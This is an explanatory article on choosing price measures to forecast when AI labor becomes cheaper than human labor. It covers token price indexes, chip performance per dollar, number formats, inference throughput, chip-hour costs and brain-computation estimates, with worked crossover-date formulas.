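# Choosing the right price measure when forecasting the cost of AI labor

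## What a forecast of AI labor cost needs from a price

The cost of AI labor is what an employer spends to have an AI system do work that a person would otherwise be paid to do. Economists and AI researchers forecast this cost to estimate when AI will undercut people at particular kinds of work, and any such forecast needs a figure for how fast AI is getting cheaper. The published figures differ widely. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses the prices of text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. It finds that prices fell 7% a year when the index compares each model only with itself, and about 40% a year when the index also allows for new models being better than old ones. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark,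 a standard test for grading models, falls 13-fold a year, or 92%.

All of these figures are defensible because they describe different purchases. The price barely changes for a customer who stays with one model. A customer who switches to better models as they appear gets more for about the same money. The price collapses for a customer who only needs results that were impressive a year or two ago and shops around for the cheapest way to get them.

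The choice of price measure can shift a forecast by more than two decades. Suppose AI costs ten times as much as a person on some task today, and pay rises by about 3% a year. AI would match the person's cost in 23 years if it gets cheaper at the slowest of those rates, and in less than eleven months at the fastest.

### The crossover date

AI companies sell the use of their models by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, which the investment firm Bond cites, 100 tokens make about 75 words. Customers pay for inference, which means running an already trained model to get an answer. The posted price is the list price per million tokens, before any discount. Models usually have one price for the tokens a customer sends in and a higher one for the tokens the model writes, so Zhu blends the two at three parts input to one part output. A model with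 list prices of $2 for input and $10 for output then has a blended price of $4 per million tokens.

The forecast compares two costs:

AI's cost per finished task = price per unit × units needed per attempt ÷ success rate

Person's cost = pay per hour × hours

The unit can be a token or an hour of rented computing, as long as the price and the quantity use the same unit. Dividing by the success rate accounts for the cost of failed attempts. An agent (an AI system that carries out a job over many steps) that gets a task right 40% of the time needs two and a half attempts, on average, for each good result. This is exact only if a failed attempt does not make the next one more likely to fail and recognising a failure costs nothing.

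The cost of human labor has to be what the employer spends, which is more than the wage. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on production tasks, takes hourly wages from US government data, multiplies them by 1.3 to cover health care, retirement and paid leave, and then multiplies by hours. An AI model estimates the hours, and experts in the field correct the estimates. The wages run from the 25th to the 75th percentile for the occupation, so the person's cost is a range. A forecaster who leaves out the 1.3 makes AI look 30% more expensive, relative to the person, than it is.

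In a hypothetical example, a model costs $5 per million tokens and uses 40 million tokens per attempt, so each attempt costs $200. At a 40% success rate, a good result costs $500 on average. A person does the same job in one hour, which costs the employer $50. The cost ratio, which is the AI's cost divided by the person's, is 10.

Call that ratio R. Suppose the AI's price falls at a steady log rate g (the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price) while pay rises at a log rate w. After t years the AI's cost has shrunk by a factor of e^(−gt) and the person's has grown by e^(wt), so the ratio is now R × e^(−(g + w)t). The crossover date, when the two costs are equal, comes when this reaches 1. Taking logarithms gives

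t = ln(R) / (g + w)

With R = 10, ln(R) is 2.30. At Zhu's slower rate, g is 0.07. If w is 0.03, the answer is 2.30 / (0.07 + 0.03), or 23 years.

Because the starting ratio enters through its logarithm, a mistake in it shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount. If the true R is double the forecaster's figure, the date slips by 0.69 / (g + w): almost seven years at the slow rate above and a little over three months at the 13-fold rate. A forecaster who expects slow price declines therefore needs a careful estimate of what the task costs today, while a rough one is enough if declines are fast. Pay growth also matters more when price declines are slow, supplying 30% of the closing speed in the slow case and about 1% in the fast one.

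The formula also assumes that the AI needs the same number of tokens for the task every year, with the same success rate, which is often false. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Progress* that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, can be cheaper per token and still cost more to run. If tokens per task grow at a log rate u, the denominator becomes g − u + w. If the price per token falls 40% a year but the model uses two-thirds more tokens each year, the cost per task stays the same, and only growth in pay can close the gap.

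When R is already below 1, the formula returns a negative number, meaning the crossover has happened. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found ratios below 1. Human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 running on GPT-4o and $2.39 running on Claude Sonnet 4, so R was about 0.04 and 0.10. Those agent costs exclude any human time spent checking the work, which may still be necessary, according to the paper.

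Checking changes the formula, because its cost follows wages and not the price of AI. In the economic model of Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a firm gives a task to AI when the cost of computing, retries included, plus the paid hours of review and correction comes to no more than the cost of having a person do the job. Suppose review takes a share v of the time the job itself would have taken. The machine's part of the bill then has to fall below 1 − v of the person's cost, and the crossover date becomes

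t = ln(R / (1 − v)) / (g + w)

where R now counts the machine's part only. If checking takes half as long as doing, the delay is the same as if the AI had started out twice as expensive. If checking takes as long as doing, there is no crossover date at any rate of price decline.

### Converting between rates

Sources quote the same kind of trend as a multiple per year, a percentage fall, a log rate or a halving time, and the forms are easy to confuse. For a price that falls by a factor of m each year:

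- the log rate is ln(m)
- the percentage fall is 1 − 1/m, which equals 1 − e^(−g)
- the halving time in years is 0.69 divided by the log rate

The table applies these rules to three trends: Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times more performance each year, Zhu's quality-adjusted price per token, and Roodman and Bye's cost of a fixed score.

| What is getting cheaper | Multiple per year | Fall per year | Log rate | Halving time |
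|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | 1.49 | 33% | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Tokens, at constant quality | 1.67 | 40% | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| A fixed benchmark score | 13 | 92% | 2.56 | 3.2 months |

When performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, the price of a given amount of performance falls by 33% a year, not 49%. A dollar buys 1.49 times as much after a year, so the same performance costs 1/1.49, or about 67%, of what it did.

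Percentages also understate the differences between fast trends. Falls of 40% and 92% seem to differ by a little more than a factor of two, but their log rates, which determine the forecast date, differ by a factor of five. The log rates for Zhu's 7% and the 92% differ by a factor of more than thirty. The two measures nearly coincide for slow trends, since a log rate of 0.07 is a fall of just under 7%. They diverge as the rate rises, and a log rate of 2.56 is a fall of about 92%.

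Rates are also often given as doubling times or in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which are factors of ten. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth in chip performance per dollar as 1.49× a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 OOMs a year. Multiplying a rate in OOMs by 2.3 turns it into a log rate. Quarterly rates need compounding. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the article with Bye, gives the price decline as 47% a quarter. Four such quarters leave 0.53⁴ of the price, or about 8%, which is the same 13-fold yearly fall. Multiplying 47% by four would give an impossible 188% fall.

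### Nominal and inflation-adjusted dollars

Nominal dollars are the amounts actually charged. Inflation-adjusted dollars (also called real or constant dollars) convert every year's amounts to the purchasing power of a single year, usually with a consumer price index. Epoch AI's figure for yearly growth in chip performance per dollar is 49% in constant 2025 dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. As log rates these are 0.40 and 0.37, and the gap of about 0.03 is inflation.

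A crossover forecast can use nominal or inflation-adjusted dollars, provided that price and pay use the same kind. Our World in Data, in the notes to *Computational performance per dollar* (2025), advises against comparing nominal amounts across years, which is sound advice for a chart of a single series. In a crossover forecast, however, the inflation adjustment cancels out. If i is the log rate of inflation, adjusting for it makes the AI's price fall faster, at g + i, and pay rise more slowly, at w − i. The sum is still g + w, so the crossover date doesn't change.

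Inflation does not cancel out if the forecaster mixes nominal and real rates. For the task with R = 10, if inflation is 0.03 and pay just keeps up with it, pay grows at 0.03 in nominal terms and zero in real terms. Posted token prices are nominal, so Zhu's 0.07 belongs with the nominal 0.03, which puts the crossover 23 years away. Pairing the 0.07 with real pay growth of zero gives 33 years. Pairing Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted 0.40 with nominal pay growth counts inflation twice and brings the crossover forward by about five months, from 5.8 years to 5.4. The mistake is easy to make because chip price series are often already adjusted for inflation, while token prices and wage tables are not. It matters most for the price measures that fall most slowly, because inflation is a large part of the combined rate.

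### From transistor to finished task

The price measures disagree so much because each one applies to a different stage in turning silicon into a completed job. The first stage is producing transistors, the tiny switches that make up chips. Forecasters have long used the number of transistors per square millimetre as a stand-in for price, though it is not strictly a price.

A common measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point) it does in a second. Dividing this speed by the chip's purchase price gives its performance per dollar.

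The cost of an hour of computing includes a share of the chip's purchase price, plus electricity, cooling and infrastructure. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out those other costs.

The price of a token depends on the price of an hour of computing, the size of the model, the software that runs it and the seller's margin. The number of tokens a chip produces per unit of arithmetic also varies with its memory and its connections to other chips. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* list, Jason Li puts yearly growth at 4.6-fold for the world's capacity to run AI agents and 2.6-fold for its computing capacity. These figures measure total capacity, not price, but they show how much the growth of two closely related quantities can differ in a single year.

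The next measure is the cost of reaching a benchmark score, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. The last is the cost of a finished task, which also includes failed attempts and human checking.

Log rates add along this chain, so we can see what a measure from an early link misses. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to ten-fold a year. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices for open-weight models alone, because anyone can download and run these models, which makes it hard for sellers to charge much above cost. The remaining fall was about three-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. That is a log rate of 1.10, nearly three times the 0.40 that Epoch AI finds for chips. A forecast that extrapolates chip prices alone omits these algorithmic gains, so its crossover date is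 too late.

A forecast that extrapolates the price of a benchmark score is more likely to err in the opposite direction. Benchmark questions come with an answer key, so grading them costs almost nothing, whereas real work usually has no answer key and a paid employee has to judge whether the result is good enough.

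## Transistor density and computation per dollar

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the oldest trend that forecasters of computing costs use. It began as a claim about cost per component. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out in 1965 that a chip with few components wastes money on packaging, while a chip with too many probably has a defect, so at any given time the cost per component is lowest at some number in between. He put that number at about 50 in 1965 and estimated that it was doubling every year. He expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, which is a log rate of 0.46 per year. In 1975 he forecast a slower doubling, every two years.

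People who cite Moore's law today usually mean density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, which does not take price into account. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, put 15.3 billion transistors on the 610 square millimetres of its P100 in 2016 and 80 billion on the 814 square millimetres of its H100 in 2022. Density rose from 25 million to 98 million transistors per square millimetre, a log growth rate of 0.23 a year.

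### Cost per transistor

A chip factory prints many copies of a chip on a silicon disc called a wafer and charges its customer by the wafer. The cost of a transistor follows from three quantities:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (wafer area × density × yield)

Suppose a standard 300 mm wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, costs $17,000 and holds 98 million transistors per square millimetre. Suppose also that its yield, the share of its area that ends up in working chips, is 60%. A billion working transistors then cost about $4.10, and the 80 billion in an H100 cost about $330. According to Epoch AI, buyers paid around $30,000 for an H100 in 2023. The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, design and the chipmaker's margin, so even a large change in the cost of a transistor would hardly affect what an AI company pays for a chip.

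Yield, the share of chips that work, falls as chips get larger. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and one defect ruins a chip, so the yield is e^(−area × defects per unit of area). With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 90% of chips measuring 100 square millimetres work, compared with 44% of chips the size of an H100. A transistor on the larger chip then costs about twice as much, even at the same density. Chipmakers recover part of the loss by switching off the faulty areas and selling the chip with the rest active. Nvidia, for example, ships the H100 with 132 of its 144 processor cores active.

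The log growth rate of cost per transistor equals that of the wafer price minus those of density and yield, so the cost falls only while density and yield together grow faster than the wafer price. That may no longer be the case at the newest manufacturing generations. Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, estimated what a factory would charge for a chip with a fixed number of transistors at each generation. Their estimate falls from $2,433 at 90 nanometres in 2004 to $453 at 28 nanometres in 2011, a log rate of 0.24 per year. It then falls more slowly, to $233 at 7 nanometres in 2018, and rises to $238 at 5 nanometres in 2020. Milind Shah of Google reported at a chip conference in 2023 that the cost of a fixed number of logic gates had stopped falling at 28 nanometres. The two accounts differ on most of the 2010s, but in both the decline had stopped by 2020.

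Public evidence on later generations is thin because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, does not publish its wafer prices. Press reports have put a wafer at about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre generation and $30,000 for the 2-nanometre one. TSMC says that a typical chip packs about 1.3 times as many transistors into the same area at 3 nanometres as at 5, and about 1.15 times as many at 2 nanometres as at 3. With equal yields and Khan and Mann's figure of $17,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer, the cost of a transistor fell by about 10% in the move to 3 nanometres and rose by about 30% in the move to 2. A forecaster who extrapolated density would have missed that increase.

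New chip generations are still worth buying because their transistors are faster and use less electricity. Part of the rise in price per transistor may come from TSMC's margin rather than its costs. Either way, a forecast based on density would now predict falling transistor prices when they are rising.

### Nordhaus and the price of computing in labor

The economist William Nordhaus measured progress in computing by performance instead of transistor counts. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) collects the speeds and costs of computing devices from hand arithmetic through mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, converts their speeds to a standard set of operations, and compares the cost of those operations with the cost of labor. Nordhaus found that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did it by hand,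 depending on the standard used. Progress was slow until around the Second World War and fast afterward.

Dividing the price of computing by wages is useful for a crossover forecast because the ratio falls at the rate g + w, the denominator of the crossover formula, and needs no adjustment for inflation.

If the entire improvement in Nordhaus's totals had come between 1945 and 2006, the log rate would have been 0.46 to 0.52 a year. Some of it came earlier, so the true post-war rate was somewhat lower. That is close to the 0.40 that Epoch AI finds for AI chips since 2023, which suggests that recent progress in AI hardware, measured as arithmetic per dollar, is not unusual.

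The series measures the price of arithmetic, though, and machines became cheaper than people at arithmetic generations ago. It shows how fast the cost of a given amount of computation falls relative to pay, but not how much computation it takes to write a contract or fix a software bug.

### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's 2026 series is the most careful recent estimate of computation per dollar for AI. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it takes every AI chip model with known sales and prices, 24 in all, and calculates

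performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Performance is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format it uses. A chip that does 1,000 operations a second on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one that does 500 on 16-bit numbers. The price is what the owner pays for the accelerator (the chip and its memory), excluding the rest of the server.

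Dividing total performance by total spending weights each chip by the money buyers spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips in the series. About $32 billion went to Nvidia's GB300, which gave 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and $15.5 billion went to the GB200, which gave 1.76 times. Google's TPU v6e was much better value on paper, at 5.88 times, but it accounted for only $1.6 billion of the spending, so it barely affected the average of 2.3 times.

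Over the whole period, the performance a dollar bought rose from about 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, in constant 2025 dollars. The trend line through the twelve quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. In the example task from the previous section, AI starts out ten times as expensive as a person. At growth rates within that interval, AI would cost the same as the person in 4.5 to 7.5 years if pay only keeps up with inflation.

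Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year, as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) to its Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300). Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. The example task would reach its crossover in about 40 years if the earlier rate continued, or in a little over three years if the later rate did.

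Most of the gain came from the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, and very little from price cuts on existing chips. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year, which happens to match Zhu's figure for AI models compared only with themselves. Blackwell already accounts for four-fifths of spending, so the switch can add little more, and the average improved by only about 2% in the last quarter of 2025. Continued gains of 49% a year depend on the next generation, Nvidia's Rubin, being as much better than Blackwell as Blackwell was than Hopper, and on buyers adopting it as fast. Epoch AI's interval does not include that uncertainty, because it comes from resampling the twelve quarters and so describes only how well a straight line fits one change of generation.

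The fitted rate is 49% a year, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. The first quarter of 2023 had slightly more computation per dollar than the two after it, because a larger share of spending then went on chips outside Nvidia's main line. The fitted line is the better summary, but a forecast should not treat the 49% as precise, because two reasonable methods differ by nine percentage points on the same twelve numbers.

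### Number formats

The older series that Our World in Data charts, from Epoch AI's hardware database, has nearly the same name but measures something different. It covers only GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells) that were designed for machine learning or used to train AI models with more than a billion parameters. Each chip model is one point on the chart, so one that sold a few thousand units counts as much as the H100. Purchase prices are in 2024 dollars, and speed is the theoretical peak on 32-bit numbers.

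AI developers once trained their models with 32-bit numbers. Over the past decade they found that models work nearly as well with 16 bits, then 8, and in some uses 4. Chipmakers responded by adding circuits for these shorter formats and devoting little of the new silicon to 32-bit circuits. An H100 does about 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and nearly 2,000 trillion on 8-bit ones. A price series based on 32-bit operations therefore misses most of the performance that buyers were paying for.

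Our World in Data notes that modern training uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic, so real performance may be higher than the chart shows. The choice of precision affects growth rates as well as levels. In an earlier study of 32-bit performance, *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found that performance per dollar for machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.1 years, a log rate of 0.33 per year. The gap between 32-bit and lower-precision performance is much wider for recent data-center chips.

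The table compares Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with its GB300 from 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar. The other rows combine Epoch AI's price ratio with Nvidia's published specifications.

| What the dollar buys | GB300 ÷ P100, per chip | GB300 ÷ P100, per dollar | Log rate per year |
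|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations per second | about 8 | about 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Transistors | 14 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Bit-operations per second | about 200 | 37 | 0.40 |
| Operations per second in each chip's shortest format | about 800 | about 150 | 0.56 |

If pay again only keeps up with inflation, the example task reaches its crossover in 46 years using the 32-bit row and in about four years using the bottom row, although both rows compare the same two chips at the same two prices.

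The row for bit-operations is the best guide for AI work. Counting 32-bit operations measures arithmetic that AI companies mostly no longer do. Counting operations in the shortest format gives a 4-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one, although it carries a quarter of the information. Multiplying by the number of bits corrects for that only roughly, because a model that runs acceptably in 4 bits does need less work to get its answers, while a model that needs 8 bits gains nothing from a chip's 4-bit speed.

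The choice of performance measure matters even for neighbouring chip generations. According to Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 on 8-bit numbers. It also has extra circuits for 4-bit numbers, and on Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure it is 3.8 times as fast. The two figures differ by 0.41 in log terms, which equals a full year of the trend.

Number formats also can only get so much shorter. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and few are left below 4 bits. Part of the past trend came from redesigning chips around shorter numbers, and that part may not repeat. A forecaster who expects it to stop should use a rate below 0.40.

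### Best chip or average purchase

A buyer may reasonably want the price of the best chip on the market rather than the average one, but the two give very different growth rates. In Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v6e has the highest performance per dollar, at 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, about two and a half times the average purchase at the end of 2025. When it first appeared, in the second half of 2024, it already gave 5.7 times the performance per dollar of the reference H100. At the end of 2025 it was still the best, at 5.9 times, and that small gain came only from adjusting for inflation. Over the same five quarters, the performance per dollar of the average purchase more than doubled.

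A series based on the best chip therefore jumps when a better chip arrives and stays flat until the next one, while the average rises gradually as spending shifts to the new chip. The average is better for forecasting what AI companies will pay in a typical year, because most of them can't buy as many of the best chips as they want, and some chips aren't sold to outsiders at all. Nvidia's best chip improved at almost the same rate as the average, going from 0.80 at the start of 2023 to 2.33 at the end of 2025, or 48% a year.

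Export rules also affect the average. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export limits, and it gave less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in late 2024 but had disappeared from the figures by the end of 2025. Excluding it changes the trend only from 49% to 51%.

Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to price because the companies design them mainly for their own data centers. Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, but for Nvidia's chips it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin. It acknowledges that this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Sales of Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e grew from 2024 on, so the lower prices raise the estimated growth rate of computation per dollar as well as its level.

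Removing Trainium2 and the TPU v6e from Epoch AI's quarterly figures lowers the fitted trend from 49% a year to 40%. Keeping them but doubling their prices lowers it to 44%. The same correction is not possible for Google's other TPUs, which Epoch AI groups with chips from smaller makers, so the full effect may be a little different.

Procurement cost is the right measure for forecasting what Google pays to run its own models. Forecasting what an employer pays requires a market price, and the rate is then probably nearer 40% than 49%. How much of the gap reaches customers depends on [rental prices and margins](#), which change separately from the chips' purchase prices.

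Adjusting for inflation moves the trend by less, from 45% a year in nominal dollars to 49%.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

All these series use the speed on the specification sheet, which a chip reaches only if its data always arrives in time. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read from memory the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and a stored record of the conversation so far. Reading often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait.

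Serving many users together raises total output, because reading the weights once can then produce a token for each of them, but each user receives tokens more slowly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a trade article, gives an example from tests published in November by the industry group MLCommons. A rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips serving 1,536 requests at once wrote 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, the same type of system wrote 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. Total output was 61 times higher in the first case, a gain that would take about ten years at Epoch AI's rate of improvement in performance per dollar. A figure for tokens per dollar is therefore hard to interpret without the speed at which users received them.

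In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presented Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which scores each chip by the inference work it can do, with the GB300 set to 1. The index accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed. According to Nexithon Technologies, the GB300 scores about 25 times as high as the H100 on the agentic workloads that Epoch AI modeled, in which an agent carries a long and growing record from each step to the next. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit FLOP/s, so raw speed understates its advantage on these workloads about tenfold.

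Much of the difference comes from how the chips connect. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks where 72 chips exchange data at high speed, and the B300, which uses nearly the same silicon, in servers of eight. In Epoch AI's model, each chip in the rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip in the server. Large models today are often mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for any one token. When the model is spread over 72 chips, each part can stay on its own chip and process many users' tokens in a row, so the system spends less time reading weights. Long agent sessions add to the load on memory. Nvidia, citing usage data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports that an agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

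The 25-fold figure comes from a model of the hardware, but measurements also show a large gain. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recordings of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at once while answering each fast enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in this test a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4, a ratio of 41, or 24 per megawatt of power. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the ratio to an H100 would probably be larger.

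Epoch AI's performance figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 did in 2025, which reduces the 25-fold advantage to about 15-fold per dollar of accelerator. This is within the range from InferenceX, a continuously updated benchmark described in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). According to a summary of the results on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, Blackwell racks produce between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper chips, depending on how fast each user needs the answer.

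These ratios are a poor basis for a general trend, however, because they compare old and new chips on work that suits the new ones. That work uses very large models with long records, which a small group of H100s handles badly. On tasks that a small model can do, the model fits comfortably on an H100, and the GB300's advantage should be closer to the ratio of the two chips' arithmetic speeds.

Delivered speed also improves on chips that a company already owns, and a series of performance per dollar at purchase does not include these gains. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia credits software with a 2.7-fold gain on one model in six months on the same GB300 hardware. Nexithon Technologies reports a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius added shared storage for conversation records to an eight-chip server and got 3.7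 times as many tokens per chip-hour. Without the storage, 60% of prompt processing repeated work that the system had already done. Both results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Gains like these are also largest while the software for a new chip is immature, so a forecaster should not extend them for years.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and estimates that the agentic capacity of the hardware in use worldwide grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for its 8-bit computing capacity. Neither figure is a price trend, but both cover the same chips, bought with the same money, so spending cancels out of their ratio. The yearly growth factor for agentic inference capacity per dollar was therefore about 1.8 times the factor for 8-bit computing per dollar, an extra log growth rate of 0.57 per year.

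Adding this 0.57 to the 0.40 for performance per dollar gives 0.97, which means the price falls by 62% a year. The example task would cross over in 2.4 years instead of 5.8. The sum is probably too high, since the 0.40 already includes Blackwell's gains from 4-bit arithmetic, which an 8-bit count leaves out, and the 0.57 comes from a single year when buyers were replacing Hopper with Blackwell. Still, for agents running on large models, a forecast based on FLOP/s per dollar alone puts the crossover too late.

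## Converting computation into hours of human work

Performance per dollar describes what a buyer gets for the price of a chip. To compare it with a wage, a forecaster also needs an exchange rate: the amount of computation that does as much work as a person does in an hour. The cost of AI labor is then

cost per human-equivalent hour = cost per chip-hour × chip-hours per human-equivalent hour

Reasonable assumptions about the cost of a chip-hour differ by a factor of two or three. Published exchange rates differ by factors of thousands.

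### The cost of a chip-hour

A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $5.68 million installed, or about $79,000 per chip, according to *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a page from the venture capital firm Wing VC. Epoch AI's figures, which cover only the accelerator, imply about $42,000 for a GB300. A fall in accelerator prices therefore affects only about half of the installed cost.

If the owner spreads the $5.68 million over five years, the rack costs $1.14 million a year. Electricity and data center space add $12,000 to $34,000 a month, and the middle of that range comes to $276,000 a year. The total is $1.41 million a year. The 72 chips provide 630,720 chip-hours a year, but some go unsold. If the chips are in use 80% of the time, each chip-hour of use costs $2.80.

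| Years of use | Chips busy 60% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $3.73 | $2.80 | $2.49 |
| Three | $5.73 | $4.30 | $3.82 |

The price of electricity matters little. Even at an expensive 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of power costs about $1.1 million, less than a fifth of the rack's price.

The number of years is harder to settle. Owners often write chips off quickly because they expect each new generation to make the last one obsolete. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* disputes this, arguing that demand for open-weight models keeps older chips earning money. Rental prices give this some support. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents for the H100, a chip from 2022, were still rising in late November 2026. Five years is therefore a defensible assumption.

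The $2.80 leaves out staff and the cost of capital. A 10% yearly return on the money still tied up in the rack would add about 56 cents. The $2.80 is also the owner's cost, and customers paid almost four times as much in a time of scarcity, $10.85 an hour for a B300.

### From chip-hours to working hours

A chip-hour produces a certain number of tokens, and an hour of a person's work takes a certain number of tokens to replace.

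Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the first of these numbers. It models a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, with 8,000-token requests and 1,000-token answers. Based on the chips' specifications, the rack would write 640,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI then compared its predictions with 111 real test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which cut the estimate to 400,000. That is 20 million tokens per chip-hour, or 14 cents per million tokens if a chip costs $2.80 an hour. This falls within Ornn's range of 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens for open-weight models on rented chips in constant use.

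Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses two methods to estimate the number of tokens in an hour of human work. The first converts the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, into roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour.

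At 14 cents per million tokens, the tokens equivalent to an hour of human work cost less than half a cent by the first method and between 1 and 14 cents by the second, METR-based method. Those figures assume short requests, but coding agents send much longer ones because their records grow as they work. Epoch AI estimates that with requests of 128,000 tokens, the same chips write about one-fortieth as many output tokens, which raises the METR-based cost to between $0.56 and $5.60 an hour.

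Even $5.60 is about a ninth of the $50 an hour that the person in the earlier example costs. The comparison holds only for work the model can do, and Kimi K2.6 may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 did.

### The brain as the exchange rate

Before AI models could do much paid work, forecasters had no token counts to use, so several estimated the computing power of the human brain instead. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil projected when computers would match it. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, made the most thorough estimate, consulting more than 30 experts. He concluded in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

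The method Carlsmith trusted most counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal's effect gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith judged that the brain's other signalling mechanisms, and probably learning too, would not add much.

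Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can imitate. Starting from the retina gave anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much computation the retina does and how the rest of the brain compares with it. All these figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build one, though a better design might use far fewer.

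A GB300 does about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a fifth of one chip supplies 10¹⁵, a brain's worth of computation. At $2.80 per chip-hour, that costs $0.56 an hour. The ends of Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, give half a cent and $56 an hour.

The same calculation for 2020 shows that this exchange rate is a poor guide to when AI will replace paid work. Carlsmith gives the V100, a leading chip at the time, as roughly $10,000 for up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them would have matched the 10¹⁵ estimate, and the chips would have cost $2.85 per hour of use over five years at 80% utilization. On Carlsmith's best guess, then, the hardware already cost far less per hour than most people were paid in 2020, but AI could do almost none of their work. Carlsmith had warned that creating the software was a substantial further challenge.

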